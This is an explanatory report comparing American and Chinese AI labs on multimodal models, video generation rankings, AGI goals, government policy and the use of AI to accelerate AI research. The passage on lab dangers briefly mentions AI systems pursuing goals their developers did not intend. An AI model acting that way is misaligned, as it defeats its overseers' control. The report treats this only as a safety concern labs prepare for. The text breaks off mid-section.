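Chinese developers have come closest to overtaking American ones in video generation. In May 2026 ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 led a ranking based on blind votes. A Google model took first place within a month, and by mid-November two versions of Seedance were sixth and seventh. One Chinese model matched Google's best at recognising images early in the year, but in late November ten foreign models ranked above China's best still-image generator.

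### Turning images and sound into tokens

A language model processes tokens, so a picture has to become tokens before the model can reason about it. Software cuts the picture into small squares, and a neural network called an encoder converts each square into a list of numbers, the same form the model uses for pieces of words. An image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels contains 4,096 squares of 16 by 16 pixels. Many models merge each block of four neighbouring squares, which leaves 1,024 tokens, about as many as 750 words of English. Sound works similarly, with short slices of time instead of squares. At 25 tokens a second, an hour of speech takes 90,000 tokens.

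The model then processes these tokens together with the words of the question. If someone asks when two lines on a chart cross, the model can combine the question with the squares that show the lines, the labels and the axis. It can struggle with small print because the encoder may lose a tiny label when it compresses that square.

Developers can build such a model cheaply by taking a finished language model, attaching an encoder, and training the connection between them on captioned pictures. The language model has already learned its concepts from text alone, so the encoder has to fit pictures into them. Developers of a natively multimodal model instead mix text with images, sound or video from pre-training onwards, so errors on every kind of data adjust the same weights. The model can then learn things that people seldom write down, such as how cloth folds or how sarcasm sounds. But pre-training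 is harder, because the developer needs huge amounts of material in which pictures and text belong together, and every hour of video uses compute that could have gone to text.

Google built Gemini to be natively multimodal, according to *隆重推出 Gemini Omni*, its Chinese-language launch post for the Omni video model. Other companies use the term more loosely. Moonshot applied it to its January 2026 model, Kimi K2.5, which it built by further pre-training the text-only K2 base on about 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images. DeepSeek concentrated on text for longer. When HKU Business School tested 37 American and Chinese models available by mid-September 2025, it left five out of the image tests, including DeepSeek's V3 and R1, because they couldn't accept images.

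### Generating pictures from noise

Most image and video generators use diffusion, which starts with random noise and removes it step by step until a picture appears. Activant Capital, an investment firm, classifies Google's Veo, ByteDance's Seedance and Kuaishou's Kling as diffusion models, so well-known products from both countries use the same basic method.

To train a generator, software blends a real image x with random noise ε in a proportion t between 0 and 1:

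x_t = (1 − t)x + tε.

The network receives only the blend, the value of t and a description of the image. In a common version called flow matching, the network learns to predict v = ε − x, the direction from the image to the noise. Subtracting t × v from the blend then recovers the image. For example, if a pixel has a value of 0.8 and its noise is −0.4, then at t = 0.5 the blend is 0.2 and the correct prediction is −1.2. Subtracting gives 0.2 − 0.5 × (−1.2) = 0.8, the pixel's original value.

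A generator making a new image has no original to recover. Many pictures fit a prompt such as "a dog on a beach", so the network's best prediction from pure noise is roughly their average, which looks like a blur. The generator therefore moves only a small part of the way toward that prediction, makes a new one from the slightly cleaner result, and repeats this, often for dozens of steps. The early steps settle the layout and the later ones fill in detail. Each run starts with different noise, so the same prompt produces a different picture every time.

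Video requires far more computation. A 15-second clip at 24 frames a second has 360 frames, and at 1,280 by 720 pixels it contains about a billion numbers. Developers use another network to compress it. If that network shrinks height and width by a factor of eight and time by a factor of four, and the generator then groups the result into blocks of two by two, 324,000 tokens remain. In a standard design every token exchanges information with every other, so doubling the length of a clip roughly quadruples the computation for this exchange at every step. This is one reason generators have produced short clips.

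Some companies instead use autoregressive models, which predict visual tokens one after another, much as a language model predicts text. Activant Capital gives xAI's Grok Imagine as the clearest example.

### Recognising images and reading documents

WorldVQA, a benchmark Moonshot released in early 2026, tests whether a model can name the specific thing in a picture. A model that answers "dog" when asked for the breed gets no credit. The benchmark has 3,500 image-question pairs in nine categories. *Seedance creates new movie-making interface*, a newsletter article, reports scores of 47.4 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, 46.3 for Kimi K2.5, 36.8 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 28 for GPT-5.2.

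With 3,500 questions, chance can easily produce a difference of one point, so Gemini and Kimi were effectively level. Kimi's 18-point lead over GPT-5.2 is much too large to be due to chance. But Moonshot wrote the test and may have favoured subjects its own model knew well, even without meaning to. Gemini's first place makes this less of a worry, though it doesn't rule it out.

WorldVQA also measures visual knowledge more than visual reasoning. A model may fail to name a rare orchid and still read a balance sheet correctly. AA-Briefcase, on which Kimi K3 did so well in July, is closer to ordinary document work, but its rating combines reading with planning and writing, so K3 could have scored well without especially good vision. The WorldVQA results also predate Google's Gemini 4, OpenAI's GPT-6 and Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, so Gemini and Kimi may no longer be tied.

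### Speech

Developers wanted models trained natively on speech because chaining separate models was slow and lost information. OpenAI's early voice mode for ChatGPT used one model to transcribe the user's words, GPT-4 to write a reply, and a third model to read it aloud. Replies took 5.4 seconds on average, and the transcript left out tone, laughter and background noise. In May 2024 OpenAI introduced GPT-4o, a single model that could take in and produce sound directly, with an average response time of 0.32 seconds.

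Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni, from September 2025, uses a component called the Thinker to process text, images, sound and video and compose the answer. Another component, the Talker, converts the Thinker's output into speech as it arrives, so the system can start speaking before the answer is complete. Alibaba published the model's weights and reported the best score of any model on 22 of 36 audio and audio-visual tests. These results are self-reported, and the comparison was with models that Google and OpenAI have since replaced. They are reasonable evidence that Alibaba was competitive in speech in late 2025, but not that it still is.

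Companies also hold back some features out of caution. When Google launched Gemini Omni, users could make videos using a digital double with their own face and voice, but they couldn't yet alter the speech in a video. Google said it was still testing how to release that feature responsibly.

### Still images

Non-Chinese models lead more clearly in Arena's rankings of still-image generators. In the week of 23–29 November 2026, ByteDance's Seedream 5.5 entered in eleventh place with 1,296 points, the highest position of any Chinese model, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Its predecessor, Seedream 5.0 Pro, had been sixth at the start of August, as IT之家 reported then. The newer version ranked lower presumably because other companies had improved faster.

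Google has updated its image models often. *Google pairs Nano Banana update with video API* lists the original Nano Banana in August 2025, a Pro version in November, Nano Banana 2 in February 2026 and a cheaper Lite version later. OpenAI's image generator, Image 1.5, topped a leaderboard in December 2025.

### Blind votes on video

Arena ranks video generators, like chatbots, by blind vote. Voters choose between two clips made from the same prompt. The table below compares each country's best model on four dates and converts the gap in points into the share of votes the leader should win against the other. The March and May figures come from Arena (2026), and the February and June figures come from copies of its tables in OpenEnvision Lab's *Multimodal Arena* and on the blog Agentpedia.

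| Date in 2026 | Best American model | Best Chinese model | Leader's expected share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Google, 1392 | Alibaba, 1267 | 67% |
| 6 March | Google, 1381 | Alibaba, 1347 | 55% |
| 12 May | Google, 1372 | ByteDance, 1457 | 62% |
| 10 June | Google, 1527 | ByteDance, 1466 | 59% |

The lead changed hands twice in about four months. Gemini Omni Flash's June score was based on only 2,649 votes, but its 61-point lead exceeded the 14-point margin of error. According to IT之家, Alibaba's Wan 3.0 entered the top three in early September but was eighth by the week of 9–15 November, behind Seedance 2.0 in sixth and Seedance 2.5 in seventh.

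Artificial Analysis runs a similar ranking, but its results are very different from Arena's. On 15 February, five of its top ten text-to-video models were Chinese, according to Asia Society's *Cinematic Sovereignty*, while Arena's top nine that month were all American. By late May, seven of the top eight models on Artificial Analysis were Chinese, with Kling just behind Seedance, according to Mentat's *China takes the video-model lead*. Arena's top ten on 12 May had only three Chinese models, and Kling was not one of them.

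Both sites use blind votes, so the difference probably comes from which models each site had listed, what prompts it used and how it handled sound. Arena's February table lists Google's Veo 3 at 1,340 points with sound and 1,256 without, an 84-point gap about as large as ByteDance's lead over Google in May. A company could therefore gain or lose several places depending on whether a site played the soundtrack. *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (gen-ai.news, 2026) reports that sound had become standard by November and that an open-weight model had reached Artificial Analysis's top three.

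As with chatbots, the votes reflect taste, and votes on single clips measure little of what film-makers pay for. A professional needs a character to look the same across twenty shots, and wants to know how many attempts a usable shot will take. Seedance 2.0 ranked above the newer 2.5 in November, perhaps because ByteDance had put much of its work on 2.5 into longer clips, reference material and editing.

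In Arena's separate ranking for editing, voters in the summer put Seedance 2.0 first, 30 points ahead of Gemini Omni Flash, which implies it would win about 54 per cent of direct comparisons. Google's own raters put Omni Flash first on 504 editing tasks. A lead this small can depend on the choice of tasks.

### Seedance and Hollywood

ByteDance launched Seedance 2.0 on 12 February 2026, days after Kuaishou unveiled Kling 3.0, as The Decoder noted. The model generates picture and sound together. Users can guide it with text, images, video and audio, for example by supplying a portrait of a character, a clip with the camera movement they want and a piece of music. It can also replace a character in an existing video while keeping the action. In *Seedance 2.0 Official Launch*, ByteDance Seed called some of the footage indistinguishable from real filming.

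ByteDance's video generator became famous through a clip of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt. The film-maker Ruairi Robinson posted it on 11 February and said he had made it with a two-line prompt (PetaPixel, *ByteDance and Hollywood Reach Agreement Over AI Video IP Rights*, 2026). Charles Rivkin, the head of the Motion Picture Association (MPA), which represents the major Hollywood studios, said almost at once that the service had used American works without permission "on a massive scale" in a single day (Mann, *MPA’s Rivkin calls out ByteDance infringement*, 2026).

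Disney, Warner Bros. Discovery, Paramount Skydance, Netflix and Sony Pictures each demanded that ByteDance stop. On 20 February the MPA sent its own cease-and-desist letter, its first to a major AI company, according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026). Gul reports that ByteDance replied that it respected intellectual property, and that it paused the model's global rollout. But in a letter of 17 March, two senators, one from each party, called the company's promises of better safeguards "a delay tactic" and told it to shut the model down. The letter is published in the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Welch Call on ByteDance to Shut Down ‘Seedance 2.0’* (2026).

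ByteDance added Seedance 2.0 to CapCut, its video-editing app, for paying users in much of the world, including the United States, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*. Seedance 2.5 followed on 31 July. It makes clips of up to 30 seconds and accepts as many as 30 images, 10 videos and 10 audio clips as references, according to ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026). Users can also edit the picture or sound at a chosen moment. Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, released on 5 November, is limited to 15-second clips, though that is 50 per cent longer than before, according to Oberoi's *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026). Google also cut the price by 30 per cent.

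The MPA and ByteDance settled their public dispute on 17 August with a memorandum of understanding. Piracy Monitor's *Motion Picture Assn and Bytedance strike MOU for IP protection guidelines* (2026) describes it as a shared framework for safeguards on Seedance and Seedream, covering apps such as TikTok and CapCut. A private agreement doesn't decide whether a company may train a model on films without permission.

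The agreement seems to have helped Seedance's business. Half of Seedance's revenue now comes from outside China, and that revenue grew nearly fivefold in six months, according to 凤凰网's *Seedance海外收入占比达50%，过去半年增长近5倍* (2026). The article attributes the growth partly to the memorandum and partly to an August deal that lets TikTok creators use Disney characters. The model's arrival in CapCut may also explain part of the increase. The growth figure comes from an unnamed person close to ByteDance's cloud business. ByteDance has since pursued higher-end film work. It opened a 4K version to all developers on 16 November and reportedly plans to release Seedance 3.0 in late December, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly plans Seedance 3.0 release in late December* (2026).

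### Why Chinese companies did well in video

Access to video data probably helped ByteDance, but it can't explain why China as a whole did well. ByteDance and Kuaishou run two of the world's largest short-video businesses, and their users upload the kind of material a video generator has to learn from. But US companies have large supplies of video too, since Google owns YouTube, and Meta owns Instagram and Facebook. Meta had no model in the top 12 of Arena's May table, so a supply of video isn't enough. Alibaba, best known for e-commerce, had the second-best model in the same table, so owning a leading short-video app isn't necessary.

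Demand is a better explanation. Chinese studios and amateurs use video generators to make short dramas, watched in brief episodes on phones. 钛媒体's *Seedance 正杀死爱奇艺们* contrasts a 2016 costume drama that had a budget of 300 million yuan, a crew of 600 and 264 days of filming with a mother who makes AI dramas at her computer after her child has gone to sleep. In the first half of 2026, Seedance needed little selling and customers had little bargaining power, according to 钛媒体's *AI短剧市场见顶，Seedance开始降价*. By September, the short-drama market was peaking and Seedance's prices were falling.

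Television producers also use Seedance. DoNews' enthusiastic column *进剧组、入片场、登银幕* reports that a seal in one popular series and a mudslide in another were AI-generated. Tencent, which develops competing models, is among Seedance's three largest customers in China. Such customers give ByteDance income and regular complaints it can learn from. Still, some of the demand must have come from the model's quality, since few people would have made dramas with the generators of 2024.

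The evidence that looser copyright practice explains Seedance 2.0's success is mixed. The model evidently let users generate famous actors when it launched, and the resulting clips gave it enormous publicity. But weak filters on what users can make don't improve the model's motion, lighting or sound, and the reported growth in overseas revenue continued after ByteDance agreed to stronger safeguards. Training on films without permission could improve quality, but outsiders can't test that explanation without knowing what both ByteDance and its American competitors trained on. American developers also face copyright claims over training data.

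American labs' choices explain much of Chinese companies' strength in video generation. OpenAI had the fourth-best model on Arena in May, yet it was preparing to shut down Sora, its video generator, when Seedance arrived in CapCut. Sacra's *Sora lost to Google and ByteDance* attributes this decision to the higher revenue per chip that OpenAI earns from coding and business customers. Anthropic, which specialises in coding and office work, had no model in Arena's top 12. Google kept investing in video and regained first place within weeks of losing it, which suggests that American companies can match any technical advantage Chinese ones have.

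On this evidence, demand and American priorities explain more of the Chinese success than data or copyright do. This supports the view that the two industries have different goals, at least in video, although companies don't divide neatly by country. Google and ByteDance both own huge video platforms and kept investing, while OpenAI, which had no comparable platform, pulled back.

### Simulated worlds and robots

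A video generator makes a whole clip from one set of instructions, while a world model generates a scene as someone moves through it, predicting each new frame from the earlier frames and the user's latest action. At 24 frames a second, a world model has about 42 milliseconds for each frame, so it can't take dozens of slow steps to remove noise. It also needs a memory, so that if a user looks away from a table and back again, the same cup is still on it.

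Google DeepMind's Genie generates interactive worlds of this kind, and its SIMA 2 is an agent that plays and learns in virtual 3D worlds. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni* lists both among the lab's projects. Tencent introduced a video world model in late 2025 that keeps scenes and shapes consistent, according to *Gemini 3 Flash delivers fast, low-cost reasoning*. Training an agent may take millions of attempts, and developers hope to use such worlds to avoid building every environment by hand. But the agent may also learn the simulation's mistakes. If a generated door opens whenever someone walks into it, the agent will learn to walk into doors. Coding agents avoid this problem because their sandboxes run real programs. A fair comparison of Genie with Tencent's model would measure how well agents trained in each perform elsewhere, which demonstration videos cannot show.

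Robotics draws on all these methods. A robot's model can take in camera images and a spoken instruction as tokens, work out what to do, and produce movements. Google DeepMind offers Gemini Robotics for this purpose. Recordings of robots at work are scarce compared with text, so generated video and simulated worlds could supply some of the missing training data. China may have an advantage in robot hardware, and the Brookings podcast put it ahead in physical AI as a whole. However, success in video generation is only weak evidence of success with robots. A robot trained on a clip that gets weight and friction slightly wrong might drop a cup, even if the clip won viewers' votes.

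## How far each side aims at artificial general intelligence

American and Chinese AI companies differ much less in their pursuit of AGI than is often claimed. The common claim that the United States pursues AGI while China pursues applications mostly compares American companies with the Chinese government. DeepSeek's founder treats AGI as his company's one real goal, and Alibaba's chief executive wants to go beyond it. The American labs that talk most about AGI earn their money from coding tools, office assistants and chatbots.

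### What the American labs say they are building

The three leading American labs describe the goal differently. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Google DeepMind's co-founder, Demis Hassabis, described it in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026) as "a system that exhibits all the cognitive capabilities the brain has" and thought it was probably a few years away. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, avoids the term. In an October 2024 essay he described "powerful AI", which would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and could work alone for days or weeks. He thought it might arrive as early as 2026.

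A system that did most paid work well but couldn't pick up a new skill from a day's practice might meet OpenAI's definition but would fail Hassabis's, because people can do this. Forecasts are also sensitive to wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a large survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some of that 69-year difference makes sense because companies need time to adopt a technology, but the researchers also found that wording alone can move an estimate by 10 to 15 years.

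In June 2026, OpenAI published its current plan, signed by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. 新智元's *奥特曼押注2028* (2026) lists three goals: an automated AI researcher, a faster-growing economy and a "personal AGI" for everyone on Earth. OpenAI thinks AI systems may be doing a considerable part of its research alongside its staff by March 2028. The second and third goals are about products and adoption, which Chinese labs supposedly specialise in. OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing on the day it published the plan, so investors were presumably part of the audience.

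Google now has different leaders for its AGI strategy and its Gemini models. On 5 August 2026 Hassabis, the person at Google most closely associated with AGI, stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported that he would concentrate on AGI strategy and scientific uses of AI, while Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and the Gemini models. Jeff Dean, Google's previous chief scientist, left at the same time to co-found Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering.

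American lab leaders also talk about the dangers of AGI more than their Chinese counterparts do. Google DeepMind (2025) described how it was preparing for people misusing advanced AI and for AI systems pursuing goals their developers didn't intend. Hassabis has since proposed an American standards body that would test frontier models for up to 30 days before release and could coordinate a slowdown. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that at the end of November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, asked labs to agree on limits to how intelligent AI becomes, with safeguards in place before each step up. Their request suggests they think superintelligence is within reach.

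### What the Chinese labs say they are building

Liang Wenfeng has said that DeepSeek's purpose is to pursue AGI since before the company released a model. In a May 2023 interview, 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), he said the new company had no direct connection with his hedge fund's trading and called AGI "probably one of the hardest things we can do next". Victor Chen, a senior DeepSeek researcher, repeated the goal at a conference in Wuzhen in November 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *China's "Hangzhou Six Young Dragons" Share the Stage* (2025).

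The fullest statement of Liang's views is the leaked transcript of a meeting with investors in May 2026. DeepSeek has not confirmed that it is authentic (Feng, 2026, *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*), but an institution involved in the investment told a Chinese newspaper that the meeting took place and that the contents were credible (EconoTimes, 2026, *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research*). Software produced the transcript from a recording, and the English version carries a warning that names and numbers may be wrong. The transcript is therefore more reliable for Liang's general argument than for any particular figure.

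Liang described the route to AGI as a staircase. The step for 2025 was chain-of-thought reasoning models, and the step for 2026 is agents. Continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after its release, comes next, followed by AI that develops better AI and finally robots. In the remarks 凤凰网 published, Liang called products a by-product of this work and ruled out video generation, 3D and world models. He considered multimodality useful to consumers but only a component, not intelligence itself. This helps explain why DeepSeek stayed with text while Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot added images and sound.

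Companies can easily say they are pursuing AGI, and doing so can attract both investors and staff. Liang said that the best people want to solve the world's hardest problems, as quoted in Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*. What a company gives up for AGI is better evidence of its commitment. DeepSeek stayed out of video, the field in which Chinese companies have done best. Liang also put up 20 billion yuan (nearly $3 billion), or 40 per cent of the company's first outside funding round of 50 billion yuan, according to The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting*. The investment also helped him keep control of the company, as Jiang (2026) pointed out in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, so commitment to AGI may not have been his only motive.

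DeepSeek's daily work is more conventional than its goal. Liang told investors that half of the core researchers were labelling data and that coding agents were the most important product for now. He said few people were working on continual learning, although he regarded it as the central problem. He explained that such research needs ideas more than chips or full-time staff, and compared it to a lucky dip. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, assigned tasks are supposed to take up no more than half of employees' time, leaving the rest for research of their own choosing. That is a real commitment to open-ended research, but most of the organised work appears to be the same agent training that other labs do.

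Alibaba has the most explicit AGI plan of any large Chinese company. At its cloud conference in September 2025, its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that AGI was certain and only a starting point towards the final goal of artificial superintelligence, which would surpass people. He described three stages in which AI first learns from people, then acts on their behalf, and finally improves itself. Alibaba had already promised 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years for AI and cloud infrastructure, and Wu said it would add to this. He had a commercial reason to set such an ambitious goal, because Alibaba rents out the computing power that his plan would require.

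The founders of Moonshot and Z.ai spoke at AGI-Next, a summit that Z.ai and Tsinghua University held in Beijing in January 2026. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* partially translates the proceedings. Moonshot's Yang Zhilin talked mostly about getting more capability out of the same training data and about longer contexts, so his route to more general intelligence is close to ordinary scaling. Z.ai's Tang Jie was more interested in what models lack compared with people, including lasting memory and an awareness of their own limits. He also warned that the gap with the United States might be widening, because American companies keep their best models closed.

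ByteDance set up a long-term research programme, Seed Edge, in January 2025. It gave the group its own computing power and longer intervals between performance reviews, so that researchers could take on projects that might fail. Their subjects include new ways for models to learn, new model designs that suit the hardware, and whatever might follow today's methods of scaling. ByteDance also sells Seedance and runs one of China's most popular chatbots, so, like Google, it combines long-term research with commercial products.

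The contrast Gul describes doesn't fit DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and ByteDance well, and they account for most of the Chinese models near the frontier. The stereotype may fit other Chinese developers better, such as Meituan and Xiaomi, which have large existing businesses that a good-enough model could improve.

Chinese lab leaders seem less worried about AGI. According to ChinaTalk, its dangers never came up in Liang's four-hour meeting with investors, though that is an unlikely place to discuss them. Chen, however, voiced concern about AI's effects on society during a rare public appearance in Wuzhen.

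### What the two governments want

Chinese policy is mainly about using AI. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership, that China's AI development should be self-reliant and strongly oriented towards applications. The State Council, China's cabinet, followed in August with the "AI Plus" policy, which covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Its main targets are more than 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030, which a country could achieve with models well behind the frontier.

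The Chinese state has shown some interest in AGI, though. A Politburo meeting in April 2023 called for attention to its development, and the Beijing city government has supported an institute devoted to it since 2020. AI Plus also supports basic research on models. Chan's judgement that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI is right about their priorities, but they also fund some research that aims for it.

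State money also reaches the companies. A national AI investment fund began in January 2025 with about 60 billion yuan. In May 2026, TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) reported that China's state-backed chip fund would be one of the lead investors in DeepSeek's round, which was then expected to raise 70 billion yuan. But Liang told investors that "the government won't give me a single cent". Both can be true if he meant subsidies, since a fund that buys shares expects a return. ChinaTalk suggests that he was promising investors sound financial management. If the fund did invest, a state body set up to promote chips put money into a company that had told its investors AGI came first.

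When Xi opened the World AI Conference in July 2026, he said that no country should develop AI alone and called for "a symphony of global cooperation" (O'Brien, 2026, *A Chinese Pink Floyd fan is giving Claude and Chat their own*). He was addressing who should take part in AI, not how capable it should become. The call for cooperation also suited China, which was supplying open models while Washington was restricting chips.

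The American government wants to stay ahead in AI. The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, has three parts: faster innovation, more data centres and power for them, and American leadership in international AI policy. The White House also wants AI to be used more widely, especially in government and the armed forces. According to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), the reasoning in Washington is that whoever controls the most advanced systems will probably dominate militarily, economically and technologically for years.

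The American government is not paying for AGI directly. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China proposed a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, but the Action Plan did not take up the idea. The Defense Department instead became a customer, with contracts worth up to $200 million each for Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. Private plans are far larger. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced that they intended to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years, or $125 billion a year, compared with about $18 billion a year in Alibaba's original plan. Both figures are planned rather than actual spending, but they suggest that the companies differ more in resources than in ambition.

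### Research beyond larger training runs

Liang and Hassabis largely agree about what AI still lacks. Hassabis thinks scaling alone is unlikely to be enough and that AGI needs one or two more breakthroughs, particularly in continual learning, persistent memory and long-term reasoning, according to TechDefused's *Demis Hassabis why AGI is closer than it looks*. Liang sees no ceiling to scaling so far, but he thinks agents are limited mainly because they can't keep learning. Unlike an employee, who remembers last month's work, a model needs the relevant background supplied again for each new task.

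A longer context window only postpones the problem. If an employee reads, hears and writes 50,000 words a day, or about 68,000 tokens, a million-token window would be full after 15 working days. The model would then have to discard or summarise some of the text, and it would still have to process what remained with every later request.

An alternative is to keep training the model on its new experience, but this can destroy what it already knows. For example, a model with a single weight might need it to be 2 for an old task and 5 for a new one. Training only on the new task moves the weight to 5 and ruins the old skill, while training equally on both leaves it at 3.5, which is wrong for each. Real models have billions of weights, and training can often find settings that suit both tasks. But this works only if training continues to include the old material, so frequent updates take a lot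 of computation.

Google researchers published one possible approach, Titans, at the end of 2024. They added a small memory network whose weights change while the model is reading. For each token, the model produces a key k and a value v, and the memory M tries to predict the value from the key. Its error is

‖M(k) − v‖²,

and the memory's weights move a small step in the direction that reduces this error. Take a memory with one weight of 0.5, a key of 1 and a step size of 0.1. If the value is 0.6, close to the prediction, the weight moves only to 0.52. If the value is 2, it moves to 0.8. Surprising information therefore leaves a stronger trace. The full design also lets old traces fade and carries surprise over from one token to the next. It was built to handle very long inputs, however, and not to accumulate months of experience.

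In January 2026, DeepSeek and researchers from Peking University published Engram, a different kind of memory that gives a model a large table of stored vectors. The model uses short sequences of tokens, such as a common name, to look up entries directly instead of reconstructing the information through many layers. The table can sit in ordinary computer memory, which is much cheaper than memory on an AI chip, so Engram suits a company short of chips. But the table's contents are fixed after training, so Engram doesn't let the model keep learning once it is in use. In May, Liang said that nobody had yet found a method of continual learning that really worked.

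DeepSeek and Google DeepMind differ on when to work on world models and robotics. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, thinks world models have little to do with the upper limit of intelligence and expects AI that can improve itself to solve robotics later. That order is a mistake if intelligence depends on learning how objects move and what actions cause. Google DeepMind is already working on world models and robots alongside Gemini. It is using compute on work that would have become easier later if language and code are enough for AI to start improving itself. Neither company has produced results that settle the question.

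Some Chinese research institutes depart further from the usual methods. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which the computer scientist Zhu Song-Chun founded in 2020 after many years in the United States, aims to build agents that learn from little data and act on their own values. Its best known is a simulated small child that explores a virtual home. In September 2025 the Chinese Academy of Sciences introduced SpikingBrain, a language model whose artificial neurons, like biological ones, stay inactive until their input passes a threshold. Inactive neurons need little computation, so the main benefit is efficiency with long texts. Neither project has come close to the leading language models in general ability, and so far they matter as alternatives in case scaling stops working.

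Safe Superintelligence, a US lab founded in 2024 by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, also departs from the mainstream. It planned to release no product before superintelligence, which makes it even less commercial than DeepSeek.

### Who originates new methods

Hassabis said in January 2026 that Chinese models might be only months behind Western ones. But he doubted that Chinese labs could "innovate something new beyond the frontier", as quoted in Neowin's *Google AI chief warns China is only months behind Western models*. He measured this against the transformer, the design that nearly all language models now use. He attributed the lack of such breakthroughs to mindset, not to a shortage of talent or hardware, according to TechCentral.ie (2026).

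Liang had made a similar complaint in July 2024, when he said the real gap between the two countries was between originality and imitation. His own goal is still partly to catch up. According to 凤凰网's account of the meeting, he told investors he wanted to cut the American lead to six months, or even three, with a fraction of the compute.

Methods do travel in both directions, though. These examples are a selection:

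| Method | First published by | Later use on the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Google, 2017 | Nearly all Chinese language models |
| Mixture of experts for large language networks | Google, 2017 | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba |
| Multi-token prediction (training a model to predict several tokens ahead) | Meta, April 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 |
| Muon (a way of adjusting weights during training) | Keller Jordan and collaborators, late 2024 | Kimi K2 |
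| Gated DeltaNet (a cheaper substitute for full attention) | MIT and Nvidia, December 2024 | Alibaba's Qwen3-Next |
| Rotary position embedding (a way of encoding word order) | Zhuiyi Technology, Shenzhen, 2021 | Google's PaLM, Meta's Llama |
| GRPO (the algorithm behind R1) | DeepSeek, February 2024 | Nvidia, Allen Institute for AI |
| DAPO (refinements of GRPO for long reasoning) | ByteDance and Tsinghua University, March 2025 | Allen Institute for AI |

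The table shows that Chinese labs do more than copy. Rotary position embedding, for instance, became a standard part of American models years before DeepSeek was well known. American companies also build products on whole Chinese models. O'Brien reports that Anysphere, the San Francisco company behind the coding tool Cursor, based one of its main products on Moonshot's K2.5.

The table is consistent with Hassabis's narrower point. All three Chinese methods improve on American research. Rotary embedding works inside a transformer, and GRPO and DAPO are based on OpenAI's PPO. But most of the recent American methods in the table are improvements of the same size. The transformer is also a very high standard. In the nine years since it appeared, it is hard to name more than one or two ideas from any country that changed the field as much. The best candidate is large-scale reinforcement learning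 for training reasoning models, which OpenAI demonstrated first with o1. Chinese labs have been near the frontier for only about three years, so the fact that they haven't made a breakthrough on that scale is weak evidence that they can't.

Because the leading American labs publish so little, the table may understate both American originality and Chinese influence. The American adopters of GRPO and DAPO in the table are organisations that publish their training methods, so the influence of Chinese research on the leading closed models is unknown. Even a secret method can help competitors. OpenAI's o1 showed that its approach worked, so DeepSeek only had to find the details.

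Continual learning would be a better test than any list of past methods, because Liang and Hassabis both consider it essential and Liang says nobody has solved it. If a Chinese lab published a working method first, Hassabis's objection would fail by his own standard. An American lab that solved it first might keep the method secret, in which case outsiders would see only that its model retained what it had learned.

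## Using AI to do AI research

The leading American labs use their own models, including some they have not released, to help build the next ones. If better models speed up research, the leader reaches its next improvement sooner, and its lead can grow without any other advantage. Anthropic's rate of progress has about doubled since October 2025, probably mostly because of AI. But the number of months by which Chinese labs trail did not clearly grow before November 2026, and although the gap in scores has widened since then, there are other possible causes.

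### How a lead could grow by itself

Researchers call this process recursive self-improvement. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides it into three steps. A more capable model does more research work. That work increases total research effort, provided the lab has enough compute to test the resulting ideas. More effort then produces a more capable model, provided good ideas don't become harder to find too quickly. Progress speeds up only if the three steps together are strong enough. For a lab to widen its lead, competitors must also be unable to get the same help from their own models, rent it or copy the results.

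Compute matters because the only way to tell whether a new training method works is to train models with and without it and compare them. An agent may write the code for many such experiments in an afternoon, but running them still requires chips.

Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has estimated how much extra research labour it takes to double a lab's rate of progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. Let c be the growth rate of compute and s the growth rate of efficiency, so total progress is s + c. To double the total while c stays the same, s has to rise to 2s + c, which is 2 + c/s times its old value. Efficiency must therefore grow 2.5 times as fast as before if compute was growing half as fast as efficiency, and 3 times as fast if the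 two were growing equally fast.

Cotra then assumes that labour and experiments matter equally:

research output = √(labour × experiment compute).

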